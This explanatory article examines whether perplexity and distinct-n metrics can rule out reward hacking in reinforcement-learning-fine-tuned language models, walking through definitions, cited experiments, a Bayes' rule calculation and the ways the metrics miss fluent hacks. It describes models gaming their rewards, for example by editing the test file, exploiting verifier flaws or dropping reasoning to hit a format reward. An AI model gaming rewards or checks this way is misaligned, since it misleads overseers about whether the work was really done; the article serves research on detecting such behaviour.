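# Can fluency and diversity metrics rule out reward hacking in fine-tuned language models?

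## What reward hacking is, and what it would take to rule it out

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system raises its training score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. It is common in language models because developers often tune them against an automatic score that only approximates what they want. A chatbot may learn to give long, confident answers because they rate well, whether or not they help. A coding model may learn to rewrite the tests its program should pass. In both cases the score rises as it would if the model had improved, so the score alone cannot show whether the gains are real.

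Papers on new training methods often offer a second kind of evidence that no reward hacking took place, namely that the model's writing stayed as fluent and varied as before. Fluency and diversity metrics take little compute to calculate. Whether they support that conclusion depends on what hacked models write and how often the metrics would detect the hacking.

### Training a language model against a reward

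A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that can already write. Fine-tuning against a reward shifts the policy toward responses that receive high scores.

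The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a model, called the policy, to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each response a single score. In the third step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each response as a whole, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step repeats many times.

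The score can also come from another language model that grades the responses, often against a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer contains. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a short program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these scores as simplified stand-ins for what the developers want. The stand-in is called the proxy reward, and what the developers want, such as correct and useful answers, is called the true objective.

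Since the model could already write before this training began, developers try not to lose that ability. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. Training then maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, take the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each response, subtract the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it, and average. The result, in units called nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the policy favors text that the reference model finds improbable. The constant β sets the price of drifting. A low price gives the policy more room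 to find good responses and also more room to find mistakes in the proxy: in the mathematical analysis of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

### What counts as a hack

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the proxy reward by exploiting errors in it, without serving the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment. Its simplest example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores 1 under the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these results at 1 and 2. Whenever the proxy and the true objective rank two policies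 in opposite orders like this, training can move from the better policy to the worse one while the proxy score rises. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible policies, a proxy avoids such reversals only if it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true objective does.

So almost any practical proxy is hackable in principle, but that is little evidence that a particular training run hacked it. Hacking also requires an optimizer that can exploit the proxy's flaw, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains. An error that the starting model rarely triggers can then become common, because training keeps favoring whatever scores high. This can happen even if the policy doesn't represent the flaw.

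Researchers disagree about how bad the outcome must be to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true objective on the starting policy's behavior, which excludes scores that never made sense. The trained policy must also do worse on the true objective than the starting policy did, so merely mediocre results don't count. In the paper's language-model experiment, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one served as the true objective. Training with no penalty for drift cut the median true score from 16.37 to 9.16, a clear case of reward hacking by this definition. With the best-tuned KL penalty, the score rose slightly, to 16.81.

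Whether a result counts as reward hacking can depend on the threshold. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The training reward climbed almost to its ceiling while the model's win rate against its starting version showed no consistent improvement, which they call reward hacking. Yet the trained model's stories still won 57.5% of comparisons with the starting model's. This is not reward hacking by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it is by the broader definition if the later rise in reward came from errors in the judge. A claim that a method "avoids reward hacking" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition it uses.

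Overoptimization is the stage of training at which reward hacking does net harm, so that the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, in which a program with known flaws checked the model's answers. Over the run, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The usual training metrics would not reveal such a decline because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the reward rises and the KL divergence stays within its allowed range, just as in a healthy run.

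Reward hacking differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. Lambert stresses that an overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward. It can earn high scores even on prompts it has never seen. Scoring the model on fresh data, the standard test for overfitting, will therefore miss reward hacking if the same reward model does the scoring.

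Training can also fail without reward hacking. Motwani and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a policy stops learning from a judge: its responses no longer differ in quality, the judge can no longer distinguish better from worse, or the judge on balance prefers the worse ones. Only the last is a hack. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which the model had to reason about two research ideas and name the more promising one. It was rewarded for giving the right label in the right format. Late in training, its responses grew very long and the reward collapsed. This was a failure and not a hack, because even the proxy fell. Then the responses shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered. The model had dropped the reasoning and gave only the label and the required formatting. The paper calls this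 a clear case of reward hacking, but the nine-token answer would be a success if the developers wanted only the right label and not the reasoning.

### The argument from steady metrics

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of fluency. Garbled text usually scores high and smooth text low, but perplexity measures "fluency rather than meaning" (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, 2026).

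Distinct-n measures variety by dividing the number of different n-token sequences in a set of texts by the total number of n-token sequences. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists it among the diversity metrics that measure only the surface of the text.

Fluency and diversity metrics are surface metrics, which measure wording and ignore whether a response is correct or useful. Papers nevertheless use these and similar metrics as evidence about reward hacking. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares two systems in which a model writes its own training questions. In the older system, the variety of two-word sequences in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps, and the questions grew wordier. In the new one, variety and length held steady, and the paper presents this under the heading of reduced reward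 hacking. Motwani and colleagues report a repetition score of 11.51 for their starting model, 13.58 after training on a fixed rubric, and 7.52 after training with their own method, which adds rubric criteria one at a time. They include the low score in their analysis of reward hacking. Human readers also preferred the new model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, which is better support for their case.

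Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. A hacked model writes degenerate text, such as repetition, gibberish or one template used over and over.
2. Degenerate text moves the surface metrics.
3. The metrics did not move, so the model is not hacked.

If the first two statements always held, the conclusion would be certain. If they hold only sometimes, steady metrics lower the chance of a hack by an amount that depends on how often each statement holds.

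Testing the first step requires a set of models that an independent measure of the true objective has shown to be hacked, and a count of how many of them write degenerate text. A set of hacks that people noticed because the text looked strange would not be enough, since it leaves out the disputed cases, where a hacked model writes normal-looking text.

The belief has a reasonable origin. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers in the 2010s trained translation and summarization systems on rewards that counted the words shared with a human-written text. These rewards gave credit for the right words in any order, so the systems produced non-fluent text with high scores. When researchers moved to rewards that compared meaning, this kind of hacking became much less frequent. The lesson from that period may therefore be specific to rewards that could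 not detect fluency, which modern reward models usually can.

Recent descriptions of reward hacking include both incoherent and fluent text. Lambert associates overoptimization with nonsensical text, repetition and sudden switches of language, but also with verbose, confident answers and with mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong result. Wang and colleagues write that the failure "rarely looks like total task collapse". *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports an exception to step 1. A reward model placed a detailed, step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored, even though the answer was wrong.

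The KL penalty is another reason to expect hacks that read well. It penalizes gibberish, which the reference model assigns low probability, but may penalize a fluent falsehood very little. However, Laidlaw and colleagues note that the penalty rises only slowly as text becomes more improbable, so a policy trained under it can still end up writing nonsense.

Some checks build step 1 into their definition of a hack. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a language model to grade batches of responses for odd punctuation, repeated tokens and templated phrasing, and treated the average grade as the severity of reward hacking. The check found that the smallest model in one family opened nearly every response with "Unfortunately". But a policy that had learned to state falsehoods in varied, natural prose would score close to zero.

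The second step requires computing the metrics on both degenerate and normal text, and fixing in advance how large a change, and in which direction, counts as an alarm. The direction isn't obvious. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) cites earlier criticism that repetitive text can have low perplexity, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. A model that collapses into repetition may therefore look more fluent than before, which is one reason to report a diversity metric as well.

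The size of a change is also hard to interpret. Without knowing how much repetition scores vary among sound models, a reader cannot tell whether the rise from 11.51 to 13.58 in the fiction experiment indicates a problem or is just noise. *SAGA* (2026), a project on Nordic languages that rewards a model for grammatical sentences, does set a threshold: it counts a model as collapsed if more than 15% of the four-token sequences in a continuation are repeats. It also compares the parser that supplies the reward with a second parser trained on other data, and flags a problem if the first accepts much more than the second. That comparison can catch a hack even when the text is not repetitive.

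Averaging weakens the second step further, because many models that reward hack do so only part of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Even at the higher rate, about 86 of every 100 outputs contain no exploit, so these outputs dominate any statistic that pools all the text.

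### How much a clean result is worth

The sensitivity of a check is the share of hacked models that it flags. A check with low sensitivity passes most hacked models, so a pass is weak evidence that a model isn't hacked. The rate of false alarms also matters. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for reward hacking, measures such errors on labeled examples. Its weakest detector, the small language model GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35% of harmless responses at the standard threshold. Anyone who uses perplexity or distinct-n to detect hacking needs to know the sensitivity and false alarm rate of those metrics.

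Bayes' rule shows how the figures combine. Call a model sound if it is not hacked, and call a result clean if the metrics raise no alarm. Then

P(hacked | clean) = P(clean | hacked) × P(hacked) / [P(clean | hacked) × P(hacked) + P(clean | sound) × P(sound)]

where P(hacked) is the chance of a hack before anyone looks at the metrics.

In an invented example, the prior chance of a hack is 30%. Of hacked models, 60% score clean, so the sensitivity is 40%. Of sound models, 90% score clean. Among 1,000 models, 300 are hacked and 180 of those pass, while 700 are sound and 630 of those pass. Hacked models therefore account for 180 of the 810 clean results, so a clean result lowers the chance of a hack from 30% to about 22%. If only 5% of hacked models scored clean, 15 would pass, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 2%.

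The same steady fluency and diversity values can be weak or strong evidence against reward hacking, depending on the ratio between the share of hacked models that pass and the share of sound models that pass. If the shares are equal, passing is no evidence either way, and if hacked models pass more often, passing should increase suspicion of hacking.

The prior also needs a source. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which hacking can be counted. A model must combine given numbers into a target value by writing a line of code, but it can also edit the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The true objective is whether the arithmetic is right, which a separate program verifies exactly. Of eight ready-made models trained on the proxy reward, two learned to hack. Using a prior of 25% instead of 30% would lower the result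 in the invented example to 18%. But a prior from one training set-up may be far too low for another. When the researchers first fine-tuned models on worked solutions, about 1.2% of which contained hacks, several models that had not learned to hack before went on to do so, one of them on 96% of problems.

The metrics can have a sensitivity of 40% even if they catch all degenerate text. Suppose that 100 of the 300 hacked models write degenerate text and the metrics flag every one. The other 200 write text that looks like a sound model's, so the metrics flag 10% of them, the same rate as for sound models. In total, the metrics flag 120 of the 300 hacked models, or 40%. Step 2 of the argument holds for every degenerate model here, but a clean result still leaves a 22% chance of a hack because step 1 fails for two hacked models in three. The 180 hacked models that pass all write fluent, varied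 prose, so more statistics of the same kind would do little to find them.

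## Measuring fluency with perplexity

Computing perplexity takes a text and a language model to score it. The scorer reads the text from left to right and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a response of T tokens to a prompt x,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where yₜ is the t-th token, p is the scorer's probability for it, and the sum runs over all T tokens. The average inside the exponential is in nats per token. If the scorer gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if it had to guess among ten equally likely tokens at each step. An average of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.39.

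Some evaluations compute perplexity without the prompt, so the result cannot show whether a response fits the question. Evaluations also differ in how they combine texts. Averaging the nats over all tokens gives long texts more weight, while a few odd texts can dominate an average of the perplexities of individual texts.

### Three quantities with one name

The formula does not specify who wrote the text or which model scores it. Papers report at least three different quantities as perplexity:

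- Outside-scored perplexity: the policy writes the text and a separate model scores it.
- Reference-scored perplexity: the policy writes the text and the reference model scores it.
- Held-out perplexity: the policy scores a fixed set of texts that it did not write, usually human-written ones.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to continue web text without toxic language. They used the larger GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the continuations. The original model's continuations had a perplexity of 9.58. Two earlier methods, which steer a model as it writes, had perplexities of 24.78 and 22.83. The new method, which gives a reward after every sentence, had a perplexity of 9.77 and cut the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081.

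These perplexities are good evidence that the trained model still writes like a GPT-2 model, but much weaker evidence that toxicity really fell, because the same automatic detector produced both the reward and the final toxicity score.

Held-out perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts language. Its basic flaw as a check on reward hacking is that the calculation never uses the policy's outputs.

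### What RAFT measured

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) measured fluency by held-out perplexity in *RAFT*. Their method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), replaces reinforcement learning with repeated selection. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B on the chosen responses from 112,000 training examples in HH-RLHF, a dataset that gives a "chosen" and a "rejected" response to each prompt. They also trained a smaller reward model, which agreed with the dataset's choice on about 75% of validation pairs. In each round of RAFT, the language model generated up to 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the language model on the best-scoring response to each prompt.

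For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose.

| Model | Average reward | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| Starting model, fine-tuned on chosen responses | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| RAFT, 32 responses per prompt | 2.294 | 4.031 |
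| PPO, stronger KL penalty | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, weaker KL penalty | 2.16 | 4.469 |

RAFT earned more reward than PPO with a smaller rise in perplexity. Dong and colleagues report that RAFT's perplexity stayed fairly stable during training, while PPO's usually got worse quickly as the reward rose. Human evaluators compared responses to 100 test prompts and preferred RAFT to the more strongly penalized PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, and to the other PPO model by 44 to 32, with 24 ties, which supports the claim that RAFT beat PPO. But they did not compare RAFT with the starting model, so we cannot tell from their judgments how much of RAFT's rise in reward from 0.772 to 2.294 was a real improvement.

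The perplexities cannot show this either. Dong and colleagues computed them on about 6,000 held-out chosen responses, so they measure how well each policy predicts text from the dataset. Models, not people, wrote these responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the data, explains that crowdworkers saw two possible model responses and picked the one they preferred, which became the "chosen" response. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also describes each example as a prompt with two model-generated responses.

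Held-out perplexity does little to constrain a model's outputs. A policy could give hacked answers 99% of the time and answer like the starting model the other 1%, and it would still assign every chosen response at least a hundredth of the probability that the starting model assigns it. This adds at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the negative log-likelihood of the whole response. Over 150 tokens, that is 0.03 nats per token, which raises the perplexity from 3.78 to at most 3.90. The RAFT and PPO models in the table all had higher perplexities than this. This isn't evidence that RAFT hacked its reward, but its perplexity would look much the same if it had.

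Perplexity also barely changed as the policy drifted further from the starting model. In runs with 8 responses per prompt, Dong and colleagues tried RAFT with no KL penalty and with penalties of three sizes. Larger penalties kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered the reward from 2.143 to 2.029. The perplexity was 3.921 without a penalty and 3.953 with each of the three. Rounding may partly explain why these values are so similar. The reported perplexities all match multiples of 1/64 or 1/32, the spacing between numbers of this size in bfloat16, the low-precision format used in training.

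RAFT's measure outlived the method's novelty: a later comparison of training algorithms, which promoted one called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, copied it.

### Why perplexity can stay level while the policy changes

Scoring the policy's own outputs avoids the flaw in held-out perplexity but introduces another. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives a response y, and ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it. For any single response,

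−log ref(y) = −log π(y) + log[π(y) / ref(y)]

Now average both sides over responses sampled from the policy. The first term on the right becomes the policy's entropy H(π), which measures how unpredictable its outputs are. The second becomes the KL divergence from the reference model. So

average of −log ref(y) = H(π) + KL(π ‖ ref)

Reference-scored perplexity is the exponential of this sum per token. It rises when the policy moves away from the reference model and falls when the policy becomes more predictable, so the two changes can cancel.

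Suppose all responses have the same length. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the KL divergence is zero. Its entropy is 2.0 nats per token, so the perplexity is e^2.0, or 7.39. During training, the entropy falls to 1.6 nats per token and the KL divergence rises to 0.4 nats per token. Their sum is still 2.0, so the perplexity is still 7.39. Yet the KL divergence over a 200-token response is now 80 nats, which is a large change. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how hard a policy has been optimized. The policy now chooses among the equivalent of about 5 equally likely tokens at each step, down from about 7. It may have settled on a better way of answering or on an exploit, and the perplexity is the same in both cases.

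The same identity holds when an outside model replaces the reference model as the scorer. If the policy scores its own outputs, the KL term is zero and only the entropy remains. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports such a figure and calls it self-perplexity.

Researchers who work on diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, have studied this problem most closely. They often rely on outside-scored perplexity because they cannot compute the exact probability that such a model gives a text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, contrast it with held-out perplexity, where the entropy term comes from a fixed set of texts and is the same for every model, so a lower score means a closer fit to those texts. When the model supplies the text, the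 entropy term is the model's own, and a loss of variety lowers the score. A model gets the lowest possible perplexity by always emitting the one text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show that if the KL divergence from the scorer stays fixed, a drop in entropy of δ nats per token divides the perplexity by e^δ. A drop of 0.1 nats therefore lowers it by about 10%.

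Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, took 3,000 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and replaced more and more of them with copies of a single passage. Perplexity fell from 14.1 to 8.9, the perplexity of the copied passage. Such a drop is usually read as a gain in fluency. A policy that gave the same well-written answer to every prompt could improve its score in the same way if the scorer did not see the prompts.

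A rise in perplexity is also hard to interpret because reward training can raise it without any hacking. A policy that fully optimizes the KL-penalized objective gives each response y a probability proportional to ref(y) × exp(reward/β). If we take logarithms and average over responses from this policy, the average log-probability under the reference model plus the average reward divided by β is nearly constant across large samples. A sample with a higher average reward must therefore be less probable under the reference model.

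Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derived this result and tested it on a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful. Across collections of responses sampled with different methods and temperatures, average reward tended to fall as average log-probability under the reference model rose, with a correlation of −0.93. Among individual responses, however, those with higher log-probability tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.38. Tan and colleagues used the log-probability of whole responses, not the average per token, so differences in length may explain part of both correlations. Even so, a sound policy could also produce a moderate rise in perplexity under the reference model.

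### How averaging hides local changes

Even when the total changes, a single number for a whole response can hide a change in a few important words. Take a 200-token response with a perplexity of 7.39, or an average negative log-probability of 2 nats per token. Suppose that training changes 5 of the tokens, and that the scorer assigns each new token about one-seventh the probability of the one it replaced, which adds 2 nats per changed token. The total negative log-probability rises from 400 to 410 nats, so the average rises from 2.00 to 2.05 nats per token and the perplexity from 7.39 to about 7.77.

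That is a change of 5%. Five tokens can reverse a conclusion, add a made-up source or give the wrong dose of a drug. Trivial edits can change perplexity much more. When Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) deleted the last punctuation mark from passages of Wikipedia, the average perplexity rose from 169.3 to 279.5 (*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*).

If one response in ten contains the five altered tokens, the pooled average rises by only 0.005 nats, and perplexity goes from 7.39 to 7.43. Measuring the loss on each token separately would reveal the spikes. But rare names and correct but unexpected facts also cause spikes, and a false statement in common words may not cause any.

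### Scorer, length and temperature

The choice of scorer can change which model looks most fluent. Kornhardt and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score text from the four sizes of GPT-2. The perplexities were 12.5 for the smallest model, 11.4 for the next, 7.5 for GPT-2 Large itself and 8.5 for GPT-2 XL, although XL is more capable than Large. Much of GPT-2 Large's advantage comes from the KL term in the identity, which is zero when a model scores its own text. Perplexities also can't be compared directly between scorers that tokenize text differently, because the average is per token, and a token may be a whole word for one model and half a word for another.

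Length affects perplexity because a scorer has little context for the first few tokens and can predict later ones better. Wang, Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages had lower and steadier values. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 together. A policy that learns to pad its answers, a common way to get higher scores from a reward model, may therefore lower its perplexity without writing any better.

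Repetition has a stronger effect. The same researchers appended extra copies of each passage's last ten tokens. With one extra copy, perplexity rose in only 2.4% of passages, and with three it rose in none. With twelve, the average fell to 4.84, from 412 for the original passages. A few extreme values inflate the original average, so the share of passages whose perplexity rose or fell is a better guide. But repeating only the last token, once, raised perplexity in 70% of passages. Perplexity may therefore worsen when a policy begins to repeat itself, then improve as the repetition increases. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found a similar mismatch between coherence ratings and perplexity from a newer scorer, Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests repetition as the reason.

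Decoding temperature controls how random sampling is. At a low temperature, the policy picks its most probable tokens more often, which reduces the entropy and usually the perplexity. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models at several temperatures and found that small adjustments reversed their ranking by perplexity, although every setting produced text with a reasonable variety of words. They recommend sampling each model at a range of temperatures, plotting perplexity against entropy, and comparing models where their entropies match. Anyone who claims that training left fluency unchanged should at least have sampled the policy and the starting model at the same temperature. Held-out perplexity avoids this problem because it involves no sampling.

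### Perplexity and human ratings

Perplexity can still be useful where it tracks readers' opinions of a text, which it does over part of its range. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations that varied in likelihood under GPT-2. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of −58.09, then fell as likelihood increased further. For continuations of 30 tokens, the length used in the paper's main experiments, the peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

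The paper gives examples from either side of the peak. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74. One that mostly repeated the prompt had −14, which at that length is a perplexity below 2. For another prompt, a string of garbled names and email addresses had −229. High perplexity can thus expose random nonsense, perhaps including the kind that reward models score highly in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were more likely than the peak. But GPT-2 had not been trained against a reward, and a policy that earns reward for repetitive text could produce such samples much more often.

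One explanation, proposed by Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, is that readers prefer text that carries about as much information (negative log-probability) as natural language usually does, because too much makes text hard to follow and too little makes it dull. The researchers had five people rate each of a set of stories and news summaries produced with several sampling methods. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the model's entropy were rated significantly higher than other texts. The worst-rated texts tended to have too little information, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

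Very low perplexity can therefore be a warning sign even when the text contains no obvious repetition. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style. Under GPT-2, the human-written versions had a perplexity of 23.69, compared with 26.69 for the output of a small model, BART-base, and 9.03 for that of the much larger Mistral-7B. The paper concludes that Mistral's text was too smooth to pass as human, though it notes that differences in register or sentence structure may explain part of the gap. Low perplexity is also normal for chatbots. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers had lower and more uniform perplexities than human answers. The starting model's responses to the same prompts are therefore a better baseline for a fine-tuned model than human text, and large changes in perplexity in either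 direction should be flagged.

Perplexity does better at comparing models that range from poor to good. Franca and Tong had nine people compare short excerpts from twelve trained models and from real web text, and turned the 300 usable comparisons into ratings. Among the twelve models, the rank correlation between low perplexity and high human ratings, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.66. The two models with the highest perplexities, both about 110, also had the two lowest ratings. But the model with the lowest perplexity, 19.3, ranked ninth in the human ratings. A program that just cycled through the 400 most common tokens, producing no sentences, had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text.

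Among competently written texts, the relationship between perplexity and quality is weak and can even reverse. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that human-written stories with higher perplexity had slightly higher quality scores. The correlations were 0.108 and 0.122 in two collections and only about 0.02 in a set from the *New Yorker*. The paper suggests that highly predictable writing relies on clichés and formulas. A policy that starts from a capable model and keeps its grammar also writes competently, so a small change in its perplexity is almost no evidence of a change in quality.

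## Measuring diversity with distinct-n and related statistics

Perplexity can fall when a policy starts to repeat itself, so papers often also report a diversity statistic, most commonly distinct-n. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it to evaluate chatbots in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They counted the different tokens and two-token sequences in the replies and divided each count by the total number of tokens "to avoid favoring long sentences". In practice, this overcorrects and gives short sentences higher scores.

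The usual definition today divides by the number of n-token sequences instead of tokens, so the score is 1 if no sequence repeats and approaches 0 as repetition increases. Take two short responses and count each word as a token:

- the drug is safe for the heart
- the drug is safe for the liver

The responses "the drug is safe for the heart" and "the drug is safe for the liver" have 14 tokens in total. Seven of these are distinct (the, drug, is, safe, for, heart, liver), so distinct-1 is 7/14, or 0.50. Each response has six two-token sequences, which makes 12 in total. Five sequences occur in both responses, and "the heart" and "the liver" occur once each, so distinct-2 is 7/12, or 0.58. Changing "safe" to "deadly" in both responses would not change either score.

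Small choices in the calculation, such as whether to count duplicate responses, can change the scores a lot. If a model gave the first response twice, distinct-1 would be 6/14, or 0.43, and distinct-2 would be 0.50. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) removes exact duplicates before computing its diversity scores, which would leave one copy with a distinct-1 of 0.86 and a distinct-2 of 1. Under that rule, a model that always gives the same answer can look more diverse than one that varies it slightly.

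### Other measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs overlap. BLEU is a machine translation metric that compares a translation's short word sequences with those in a human translation. Self-BLEU compares each output with the model's other outputs instead, so a high value means low diversity.

The n-gram repetition rate of a text is the share of its n-token sequences that occurred earlier in it, which equals 1 minus its distinct-n. SAGA's threshold for collapse uses this rate with four-token sequences. A related score, which Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) call self-repetition in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, measures repetition between outputs. For each four-token sequence in an output, it counts how many other outputs contain that sequence. It then sums the counts for each output, adds 1, takes the logarithm and averages the results over all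 outputs.

The compression ratio is the size of a set of texts divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which stores repeated passages only once. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses it to measure the variety of a model's arguments, mainly because it is fast. Scores that compare every pair of outputs are much slower. Shaib and colleagues estimated that they would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for a dataset of about 50,000 instructions.

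Embedding-based diversity is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. It is close to 0 if all the texts mean much the same, even if they use different words.

The average distance between pairs of responses can be high even when the responses have little variety, because two clusters that are far apart are enough to produce a high average. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 recommendations from each. A model trained on reward alone named Tokyo 97 times. A model also rewarded for the average distance between its responses named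 New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times.

Embedding-based diversity also ignores whether a response is correct. Ten false answers on ten different topics are as diverse as ten true ones.

### Where the repetition occurs

The same statistic can answer different questions, depending on which texts go into it:

- Within one response: the score is computed for each response and then averaged. It falls when a response loops or repeats phrases.
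- Across responses to one prompt: several responses to the same prompt are pooled, and the scores are averaged over prompts. The result falls when the policy gives nearly the same answer every time.
- Across prompts: one response to each of many prompts goes into a single pool. The score falls when the same wording appears regardless of the question.

Each of the two responses about the drug has a distinct-2 of 1 by itself, although the pooled score is 0.58. A score computed within each response would therefore miss that the two are nearly identical. A policy that gives one fixed answer to each prompt can still have high diversity across prompts, because the prompts differ. A policy that begins every answer with the same template may show little change in its within-response score.

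*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) measured diversity both across responses to one prompt and across prompts, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt requires random sampling, because greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce 16 identical responses from any model.

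### How length changes the score

Longer texts tend to have lower distinct-n because common words and phrases recur. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of training methods, shows how large this effect can be. The paper argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for training language models on human preferences. It favors REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples k responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other k − 1. Training makes responses that beat this average more likely and the others less likely.

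One of their experiments used the same model and data as the RAFT experiments, LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF. It also included direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The table lists the methods in order of response length.

| Method | Average length (tokens) | Held-out perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
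| PPO | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 39.0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 52.8 | 28.9 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 29.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 62.4 | 30.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 33.8 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

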